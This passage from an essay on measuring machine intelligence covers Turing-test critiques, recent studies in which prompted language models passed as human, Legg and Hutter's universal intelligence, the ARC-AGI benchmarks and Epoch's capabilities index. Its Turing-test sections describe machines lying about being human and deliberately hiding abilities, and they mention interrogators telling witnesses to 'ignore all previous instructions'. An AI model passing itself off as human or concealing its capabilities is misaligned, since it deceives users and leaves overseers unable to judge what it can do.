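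The psychologist Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, had nearly the opposite worry. He agreed that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but thought the test was so hard that it was useless. An interrogator could ask "subcognitive" questions, which probe the associations people pick up by living in a human body and culture. For example, people recognize a word faster if they have just seen a related one, so an interrogator who knew the typical delays could check whether a witness showed them. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, added that such questions could even reveal physical differences between the witnesses. On his view the test detects "culturally-oriented intelligence", and an intelligent machine that had not lived a human life would fail.

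The organizers could hide reaction times, just as Turing hid voices, and few interrogators would think of such questions. A program can also recover some of people's associations from the statistics of a large collection of their writing. French's prediction that machines would fail was therefore more likely to be wrong than his point about what the test detects.

The test also rewards lying. A machine that refused to lie would lose as soon as someone asked whether it was a machine. To pass, a machine must also hide its strengths. Turing expected interrogators to set arithmetic problems, and wrote that a machine built for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes". In his sample dialogue, the witness takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives an answer that is 100 too low.

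Defenders of the test can fairly say that convincing deception takes skill, since the machine has to work out what a person would know and what mistakes a person would make. But it is an odd basis for measuring intelligence, because a machine that gets better at arithmetic does no better in the game unless it also hides the improvement.

### From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

Block also doubted the judges, citing ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. ELIZA looks for key words and ranks them. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so "My father is afraid of everybody" gets a reply such as "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It also turns "you" into "I", brings back earlier remarks that contained "my", and gives stock replies when everything else fails. Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to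 it in private.

Programs of this general kind dominated the Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in 1991. The first winner received $1,500, and the sponsor reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test. PC Therapist fooled half the judges in 1991, when the rules limited each conversation to one topic. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that simple questioning easily exposed the entrants of the following decade and that leading researchers called the contest an embarrassment.

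In 2014 the organizers of another contest announced that the program Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by fooling 33 percent of the judges. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which made its clumsy English and gaps in knowledge easier to excuse. The organizers treated Turing's forecast as the pass mark. The trial was also too small to test that forecast, which was about how an average interrogator would do.

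### The first controlled passes

Jones and Bergen released the first version of their study in 2025 and published it in May 2026. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays participants in research. Each person played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator chatted with a human witness and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

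Some of the models received only a basic prompt, which said that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. It also included the game's instructions and some recent news. Other models were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| System | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, overall |
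|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA was included to check that the interrogators could spot a weak imitation. A machine could win 50 percent of the time either because it was very convincing or because the interrogators weren't trying. They usually identified ELIZA as the machine, so they could tell a weak imitation from a person. With the persona, both newer models passed, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person.

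The table also shows that Turing's forecast set a low bar. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa exceeded its implied 30 percent overall, even without a persona. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, fell only three percentage points short among the Prolific participants.

Five minutes may seem too short, so Jones and Bergen ran a further study of 396 games, each lasting 15 minutes, with 205 Prolific participants. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, won 59 percent of its games, LLaMa won 56 percent and ELIZA won 17 percent. Both language models used the persona, and both passed.

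The interrogators rarely asked the kind of questions Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61 percent of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. When they explained their choices, they mostly mentioned style and the flow of the conversation. One of the more reliable reasons for calling a witness human was that the witness didn't know something.

Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, which counts against French's prediction. Jones and Bergen suggest that the models had read many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators did better when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, although those who tried this may have been better interrogators anyway.

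### How results depend on judges and prompts

The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Jones and Bergen argue that the pass still counts, because every AI system needs some instructions and a model without any would admit to being an AI. Bergen did say in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take.

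In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own prompt for a Turing test in Finnish. The prompt called for short, casual answers, small hesitations and occasional inconsistency, with the aim "not to appear intelligent or helpful". Thirty-six people then played games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the judges would detect the model, because Finnish is less common in training data and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. But of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

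The judges' beliefs about AI helped the model. In 23 cases a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and only two of those judgments were correct. The same model might do worse once people learn that it can write slang.

This is weaker evidence than the American study. There were so few verdicts that the result is compatible with judges being right anywhere from about a third to two-thirds of the time, and the study didn't include ELIZA to check that they could spot a poor imitation. Counting "not significantly different from chance" as a pass also makes passing easier when there are fewer judges. The program also gave the model the length of the human's answer, which may have helped it.

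Whether a machine passes depends on the group and the setting. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear, a result closer to what French expected. In speech, *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that listeners judged the best system human 38 percent of the time in English, against 87 percent for real speakers. Turing deliberately excluded voices, so this doesn't invalidate the text results.

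### Why a pass is not a measurement

Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, defines the test as one of "human-level intelligence", so a pass can show at most that a machine has reached that level. Block noted that "intelligent" in this debate means having thought or reason at all, not being more intelligent than someone else. The test was never meant to supply the scale that Kelly says is missing.

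Win rates are a poor scale for machine intelligence. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o scored about the same as ELIZA, although GPT-4o can translate, write programs and answer questions on thousands of subjects, and ELIZA can do none of these things. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Adopting a persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 points without adding to its knowledge of mathematics or science. Among Prolific participants, GPT-4.5 led LLaMa by 11 points, while the newer GPT-5 led it by only 4, though the comparison is rough because of the longer games.

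Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, meaning how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. This explains how a machine can seem more human than real people do. It also makes the test useless for ranking systems beyond the human level, since a machine that could prove theorems no mathematician can prove would have to hide that ability to pass.

Longer games, expert interrogators and verdicts given as probabilities would make the results more informative but would not remove this ceiling. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) removes people from the game. One model imitates another, which asks the questions and decides whether it is talking to a copy of itself. This could separate systems that all pass as human, but it would still reward imitation, so a stronger model with a different style could lose.

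### Moving the goalposts

Enthusiasts often complain that skeptics change the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Turing described a similar reaction in 1950. People kept telling him that no machine would ever do some particular thing, such as learn from experience, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. If he described how a machine might do one of these things, they were unimpressed because they thought any mechanical method was "really rather base".

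More recently, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a passage written before the latest results, said that the 2020 model GPT-3 was not close to passing, partly because it "neither perceives nor acts", though Turing's game requires neither. When the 2025 version of Jones and Bergen's study appeared, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Large language models pass the Turing test*, did not count AI as having passed until it did so under further conditions.

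The skeptics' best answer is that the old standards were poor proxies for intelligence. Conversation, like an IQ test, tells us more about a person's other abilities than about a machine's. Dropping a test after learning this is no more dishonest than replacing a benchmark, such as an early set of ARC puzzles, that the best systems have nearly mastered.

An objection is more likely to be a correction than an excuse if someone raised it before the machine succeeded. Block raised his more than four decades before, and McDermott traces the lookup-table argument to a 1956 remark by the computer scientist John McCarthy. Worries about gullible judges are almost as old as ELIZA.

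The recent test results are a bigger problem for French's position. He held that any machine that passed would be intelligent, and that no machine without human experience could pass a rigorous test. Anyone who still believes both must say that the recent tests were not rigorous. That answer is fair for now, because French had described the harder questions by 1990 and the interrogators in these studies mostly made small talk. It would no longer be fair if a model passed a long test built around his questions and his supporters then asked for a different test.

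## Defining intelligence as one quantity

Turing avoided defining intelligence, but other researchers have tried to define it as a single mathematical quantity and then work out how to measure it. Such a quantity need not be capped at the human level, and a machine could not score higher by imitating human weaknesses.

The best-known definition comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They compared dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, looked for what the definitions had in common, and arrived at their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula.

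### Universal intelligence

An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to those actions. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing, and the agent then chooses an action.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, somebody tosses two coins, and the agent guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which is correct half the time. If the coins are biased, another guess may win more often, and an intelligent agent will notice this after a while and switch.

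An agent's universal intelligence, written Υ, adds up its results in every possible environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

- π is the agent.
- μ is an environment. The sum (Σ) covers every environment that a computer program can describe, as long as the total reward on offer is never more than 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on a particular general-purpose computer, the reference machine.
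- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of the environment. It halves with every extra bit of complexity.

The environments need weights because there are infinitely many of them, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth, and 58 would be counted wrong on an intelligence test. This weighting rewards agents that make the simple guess.

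For example, suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits and weights of 1/4 and 1/32. Agent X earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, so its score is 0.9/4 + 0.1/32 = 0.228. Agent Y earns 0.5 and 1.0, which gives 0.156. Y collects more reward in total, but X scores higher because it does better in the simpler environment.

| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with complexities 2 and 5 | Score with complexities 5 and 2 |
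|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| Y | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.266 |

Legg and Hutter also worked out how some familiar kinds of agent would compare. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would score very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which action has led to the most reward after each observation would score higher, since it would learn something in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, would score highest. It considers every environment that fits what it has observed so far, weights each by the same 2^(−*K*(μ)), and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter were unsure where humans would rank, but thought they might not score especially high, because much of the brain specializes in handling information from our own senses.

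The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1. Intelligence in this sense therefore could not keep doubling forever.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers who argue that every formula for intelligence has an equally plausible rival, start from nearly the same informal definition as Legg and Hutter. Legg and Hutter address the problem of rival weights by deriving the weights from a general principle instead of picking them by hand. Whether this works depends on *K*.

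### Why nobody can compute the score

No general method can find *K*. To show that a 50-bit program is the shortest description of an environment, someone would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those keep running without producing anything, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. The complexities of 2 and 5 in the example above were assumptions.

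Legg and Hutter accept this but reply that a definition is different from a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern that would allow a shorter description. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, so statisticians check for many common ones. If randomness were defined as passing those checks, anyone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random.

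I think this is a good reply, and it also applies to benchmarks. Defining intelligence as success on a fixed set of tests encourages developers to build systems for those tests. A definition that nobody can compute exactly may still be useful if people can approximate it, and the length of any program that describes an environment is an upper limit on that environment's complexity.

### The choice of reference machine

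Dependence on a reference machine is a more serious problem. The same environment may need a long program in one programming language and a short one in another. Environments built out of lists get short programs, and therefore large weights, on a machine suited to handling lists, as rule-based environments do on a machine suited to logical rules.

In the example, another reference machine might reverse the two complexities, so that the first environment takes 5 bits and the second takes 2. Y then wins by 0.266 to 0.053, although neither agent has changed.

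Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has a suitable translation program, and a theorem shows that changing machines alters *K* by at most the length of that program. A few hundred bits of translation matter little when the complexities run to millions of bits, but they can greatly affect the weights, because 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. In the example, each complexity changes by only three bits.

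Legg and Hutter knew that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly capable agents if the machine was simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect could be large. They describe an environment in which one first action leads to the maximum reward forever and any other leads to no reward. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight. Every agent that starts with the rewarded action scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, however well it acts later.

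If AIXI would not take the lucky action first, it scores near the bottom, even though it is supposed to be the perfect agent. Another choice of machine makes "do nothing" almost the best possible policy. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Nobody would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural. However, no one has managed to define a natural machine. One suggestion is to allow only machines that can run a standard machine's programs with a short translation, but someone would have to choose the standard. The restriction also may not help much. In one of Leike and Hutter's constructions, a machine that needs a translation of only about 10 bits can still make AIXI follow almost any policy whose expected reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum.

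This proves a version of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that a rival model always exists. It does not show that sensible machines would give different results for real systems. That can only be settled by trying some.

### An approximate test

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a working test based on the formula, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They avoided calculating *K* by generating programs at random, one bit at a time, which makes any particular 10-bit program twice as likely as any particular 11-bit program. Simple environments have shorter programs and so appear more often, which means an agent's average reward over the sample approximates its weighted score.

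Their reference machine was BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, to which they added a command that produces random values. They threw away programs that used more than 1,000 computation steps in a turn, since these might never finish. They also ran each environment twice, once with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

Legg and Veness tested six simple agents, which finished in the expected order in runs of 100,000 turns. From lowest score to highest, they were an agent that acts at random, one that repeats the action with the highest average reward so far, three versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI did less well in shorter runs because it learned slowly, and better when it had more time to plan. The results were much the same when Legg and Veness changed details of the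 machine, such as the number of symbols it used.

This kind of evidence first won acceptance for Binet's intelligence scale, whose scores agreed with what teachers already believed. The evidence here is limited, though, because the agents were simple and small changes to BF are a weak substitute for trying very different machines. Legg and Veness described their result as a single data point, but they found it encouraging that BF was the first and only machine they had tried.

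Legg and Veness also mention a related test by other researchers, which used tiny artificial environments with a random structure. People did no better on it than basic Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspected that the structure suited algorithms better than humans. If so, a test can follow a formal definition of intelligence quite closely and still fail to measure most of what makes people more capable than a simple program.

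Even if everyone agreed on a machine, they might not agree that simple environments should count more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for weighting them. Preferring simple explanations may help an agent, but that doesn't mean success in simple environments matters more to us.

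Describing the work of running a hospital ward surely takes far more than 1,000 bits, but even at 1,000 bits, that environment's weight would be about 10⁻³⁰¹. There are so many complex environments that their combined weight is still large, but hardly any of them resemble a hospital. Legg and Veness found many of the 30-symbol programs in their sample "quite incomprehensible".

They suggest that a more elaborate reference machine could imitate the real world and weight each problem by how often it comes up. The score would be much more relevant, but the machine would be far harder to build. Someone would also have to decide whose problems to count, a decision the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

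### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

Some critics have argued that a general measure of intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, the theorem is that all problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem has equal weight.

For example, suppose a predictor sees one binary digit and has to guess the next. The possible sequences are 00, 01, 10 and 11. A predictor that always guesses the same digit again is right about 00 and 11, and one that always guesses the other digit is right about 01 and 10. If all four sequences are equally likely, every predictor is right half the time. But if 00 and 11 each come up 40 percent of the time and the other two 10 percent each, the first predictor is right 80 percent of the time and the second only 20 percent.

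The theorem does imply that a measure with equal weights would be useless, because every system would get the same score. Legg and Hutter point out that it does not apply to their formula, whose weights are unequal. It also doesn't imply that all sets of weights are equally good. The world has a great deal of structure, and a system that can exploit it will do better than one that cannot on most problems people care about. A general measure must therefore favor some problems over others, and whoever designs it needs a reason for the ones they choose.

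In a related result, Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. If two agents would act differently at some point, someone can design an environment that leads them to that point and then gives full reward forever for the first agent's choice and nothing for the second's. Even AIXI does not dominate an agent that never does anything. This limits Felten's reply to Kelly, which was that one mind is clearly smarter than another if it is better at everything. Felten's argument still works for a limited list of abilities, such as the skills of a center fielder.

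### Skill relative to experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as a different quantity, the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or large amounts of training. For example, they can write good moves into a chess program or let it play millions of practice games.

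Roughly, a system's score on a task is how far it had to generalize, divided by the sum of its prior knowledge and its experience of the task. How far it had to generalize means how hard it was to get from what it had already encountered to the skill it reached. The system's intelligence is its average score over a chosen range of tasks. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 100 hands and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

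Legg and Hutter had already rejected part of this idea, writing that we don't normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses, and that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Their formula does reward fast learning, since an agent that learns slowly misses out on reward, but it doesn't account for how much knowledge the designers built in.

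The two definitions therefore differ on Block's imaginary machine, which holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. Legg and Hutter say that they "simply do not care" how an agent gets its results, so a big enough table could be extremely intelligent. Chollet's definition would give it almost no intelligence, because its designers supplied all its replies. Legg and Hutter's quantity seems more useful for finding out what a machine can do today. Chollet's is a better guide to how the machine would perform on a task nobody had prepared it for.

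Chollet's formula has the same difficulties. It also uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly, and the average depends on the range of tasks. Chollet acknowledges this dependence and uses the range of tasks that humans can learn. That gives the measure a clear meaning, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to making human abilities the standard.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet also published a set of puzzles intended to capture his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of colored grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape or to keep only the largest object. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

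The puzzles limit both parts of the denominator, prior knowledge and experience. They require only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. A solver sees only a few example grids for each rule, and the final test uses hidden puzzles so that nobody can memorize the answers. People find most of the puzzles easy, and paid online workers averaged about 77 percent on the first version.

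Progress on the puzzles was slow for five years. In 2024, a contest called ARC Prize drew 1,430 teams, and the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 percent (ARC Prize, 2024). That December, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 88 percent at an estimated cost of $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher for about $12 per puzzle. The cost was lower largely because GPT-5.2 made fewer parallel attempts at each puzzle.

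Chollet called o3 a real breakthrough in adapting to new tasks but did not think it was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The ARC Prize foundation (2025) concluded that the benchmark had "pinpointed the arrival" of reasoning systems, an event it considered as important as the invention of language models.

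ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but harder rules. The average human tester solved about 60 percent of the puzzles, and at least two people solved each one. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 contest scored only 24 percent. The contest limits computing power, so its scores usually trail those of the large commercial models. By late December 2025 the company Poetiq had scored 75 percent on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2, for less than $8 per puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) described that score as well above the human level.

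Chollet and colleagues attributed the year's progress mainly to "refinement loops", in which a system proposes a solution to a puzzle, checks it and improves it over many rounds. ARC Prize still thought that AGI would need new ideas.

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contest on December 4. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and that four teams passed the 85 percent required for the main prize. Competitors had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes an entry that scored 87 percent on the public leaderboard with four graphics processors and 12 hours of running time. Its author credits many separate improvements rather than a single new idea.

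### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of colored squares and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. It has to experiment to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games.

ARC-AGI-3's scoring is closer to Chollet's definition than that of the earlier versions. It compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A score of 100 percent means the system finished every level at least as efficiently as these people. A system that wins only after long trial and error therefore gets less credit.

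At the launch, the best verified score was 0.51 percent. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78 percent. OpenAI was surprised that the score was still so low, because the same model had recently solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the failure to the way the test ran the model. The official software did not let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. The score tripled when OpenAI allowed this and let the model condense long records of play.

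ARC Prize now reports results for both arrangements. With its standard software, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results in the first row below, and Faisal gives the later results.

| Model | Standard software | Provider adapter |
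|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

GPT-6 Astra's test run cost about $26,000 with the standard software and $19,000 with the adapter. Reducing its reasoning to a medium setting raised the cost with the standard software to $48,000, because it needed more moves to finish each game. It scored 38.6 percent at that setting. With the best setup, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize.

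A score near 100 percent therefore means that the best systems now learn from experience within these games at least as efficiently as people do. The gap between the two columns is so large that it is hard to say whose efficiency the test measures. The standard software allows a fairer comparison between companies, but the adapter is closer to how people would use the models. Scores are also capped at 100 percent, so two systems that both beat people on every level get the same score, even if one needs half as many actions as the other.

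ARC Prize took the 2026 results as a sign that AI can work through open problems exhaustively once somebody has stated them formally. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what it calls the "invention gap", the ability to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

ARC Prize says that the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so it has to replace each version once AI catches up. This may look like moving the goalposts, but Chollet published his definition before any of these systems existed. ARC-AGI-4 will be harder to defend on these grounds if its problems require inventions that most people could not produce either, because a machine that failed it might already be able to learn everything an ordinary person can, just as efficiently.

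### What the ARC scores leave out

The ARC tests limit what a system can learn during the test, but not what it learned before. A person takes them with a lifetime of ordinary experience, while a language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text, to which its developers may have added practice puzzles of the same kind. Keeping the test puzzles hidden prevents a system from memorizing the answers, but developers can still give it a great deal of relevant practice. The winners of the 2025 contest, for example, used hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24 percent.

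ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost per task, on the grounds that intelligence includes solving problems efficiently. The cost per task is useful to know, but it is not the quantity in Chollet's formula. A model can be cheap to run because its developers spent a lot of money training it.

Some small models come much closer to the original idea. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card, using only ARC puzzles. It solved 44 percent of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 7 percent in ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.2 scored about twice as high on ARC-AGI-1 after training on vastly more text. If only ARC puzzles counted, Vakde's model might well be more intelligent than GPT-5.2 by Chollet's definition. But GPT-5.2 can also write software and translate between languages, so the ranking would probably change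 if a wider range of tasks counted, and ARC scores can't show which range is right.

Scores on the three versions also cannot be combined into one scale of progress. The best scores rose above 85 percent on the first version, started low on the second and rose again, then dropped below 1 percent on the third. AI systems did not get worse each time a new version appeared. Each percentage shows how systems compare on one set of problems, but there is no fixed rate for converting points on one version into points on another.

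### A recent alternative

Researchers are still proposing new formulas. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of the system's full description. A short program that can do many different things therefore scores high. A multiplication table has to grow to cover larger numbers, while a short program can multiply numbers of any size. Choi says the program "knows" multiplication and the table has only memorized it. By his estimate, a version of Block's machine for 100-word conversations would score about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

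Choi's formula separates memorizing from generalizing, as Chollet's does, but it does not give a single number for a whole system. The count of outputs depends on the subject, so the same system has one value for arithmetic and another for chess. Choi does not regard this as a defect, because he thinks intelligence is always about something in particular. An overall score would still require combining the separate values.

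## Pooling many benchmarks into one index

Scores on different benchmarks, like those on the three versions of ARC-AGI, are not directly comparable. But when some models have taken the same two tests, their results show roughly how much harder one test is than the other. With enough of these overlaps, a statistician can estimate where all the tests and models fall on a single scale. This method uses existing benchmarks and doesn't require a definition of intelligence.

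The best-known scale of this type is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the paper, and some of its researchers helped write it. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index itself is an independent product.

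### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark can only distinguish between models whose ability is fairly close to its difficulty. For example, GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score 0 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. At the other extreme, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, although o3 is the better model.

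Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best systems score too high to be told apart. Any one benchmark can therefore track progress only for a short time. Developers also test their models on different benchmarks, so two models may have no test in common.

### The equation

Ho and colleagues assume that one number can describe a model's capability and that the same scale can describe how hard a benchmark is. The expected score is

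score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*))

- *C* is the model's capability.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases.
- σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Suppose α is 1. A model 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty should score 88 percent, and a model 1 unit below it should score 27 percent. Two models with those scores are therefore 3 units apart. If the better model improves by another 3 units, its score rises only from 88 to 99 percent, because the curve flattens near 100 percent.

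Models that take more than one test then link the tests. Suppose model X takes only an easy test and scores 27 percent. Model Y scores 88 percent on the easy test and 27 percent on a hard one. Model Z takes only the hard test and scores 88 percent. If α is 1 for both tests, Y is 3 units above X and Z is 3 units above Y. Z is therefore 6 units above X, although they never took the same test. Y's two scores also show that the hard test is 3 units harder than the easy one.

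Ho and colleagues compare this to chess puzzles, which can have ratings on the same scale as the players who try to solve them. Their method is close to item response theory, but they treat a whole benchmark as one question because many testers publish only the overall score.

The slope matters because task difficulty varies more within some benchmarks than within others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which tests machine-learning skills, with ARC-AGI. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

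| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at separating models near its level of difficulty, but it saturates sooner. A rapid rise in scores on such a benchmark may therefore reflect only a modest improvement in the models.

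### Fitting the scale

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores there would have been if every model had been tested on every benchmark. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since these would be poorly connected to the rest. Epoch ran some of the tests itself and collected the other results from elsewhere, often from tests run under different conditions.

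Ho and colleagues then used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. They gave it no information about when a model came out or how much computing power went into the model. Newer models generally ranked higher, though nothing in the method forced them to.

The scores alone do not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score, because the differences stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly measure the same temperatures with different zeros and units. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

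A score of 150 is therefore not 1.5 times as good as a score of 100. Epoch AI calls the absolute values "meaningless by themselves" and recommends comparing models. It also says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, which is a much stronger claim than that the models are ranked correctly.

Looking up typical benchmark results makes an index score more concrete. For example, a version of GPT-5 mini with an index score of about 142 got 78 percent on a mock version of a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, but only 19 percent on FrontierMath.

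### The scores

The figures below come from Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026. Epoch fixed the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so they have no intervals. Every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its estimated score relative to those two.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
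| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
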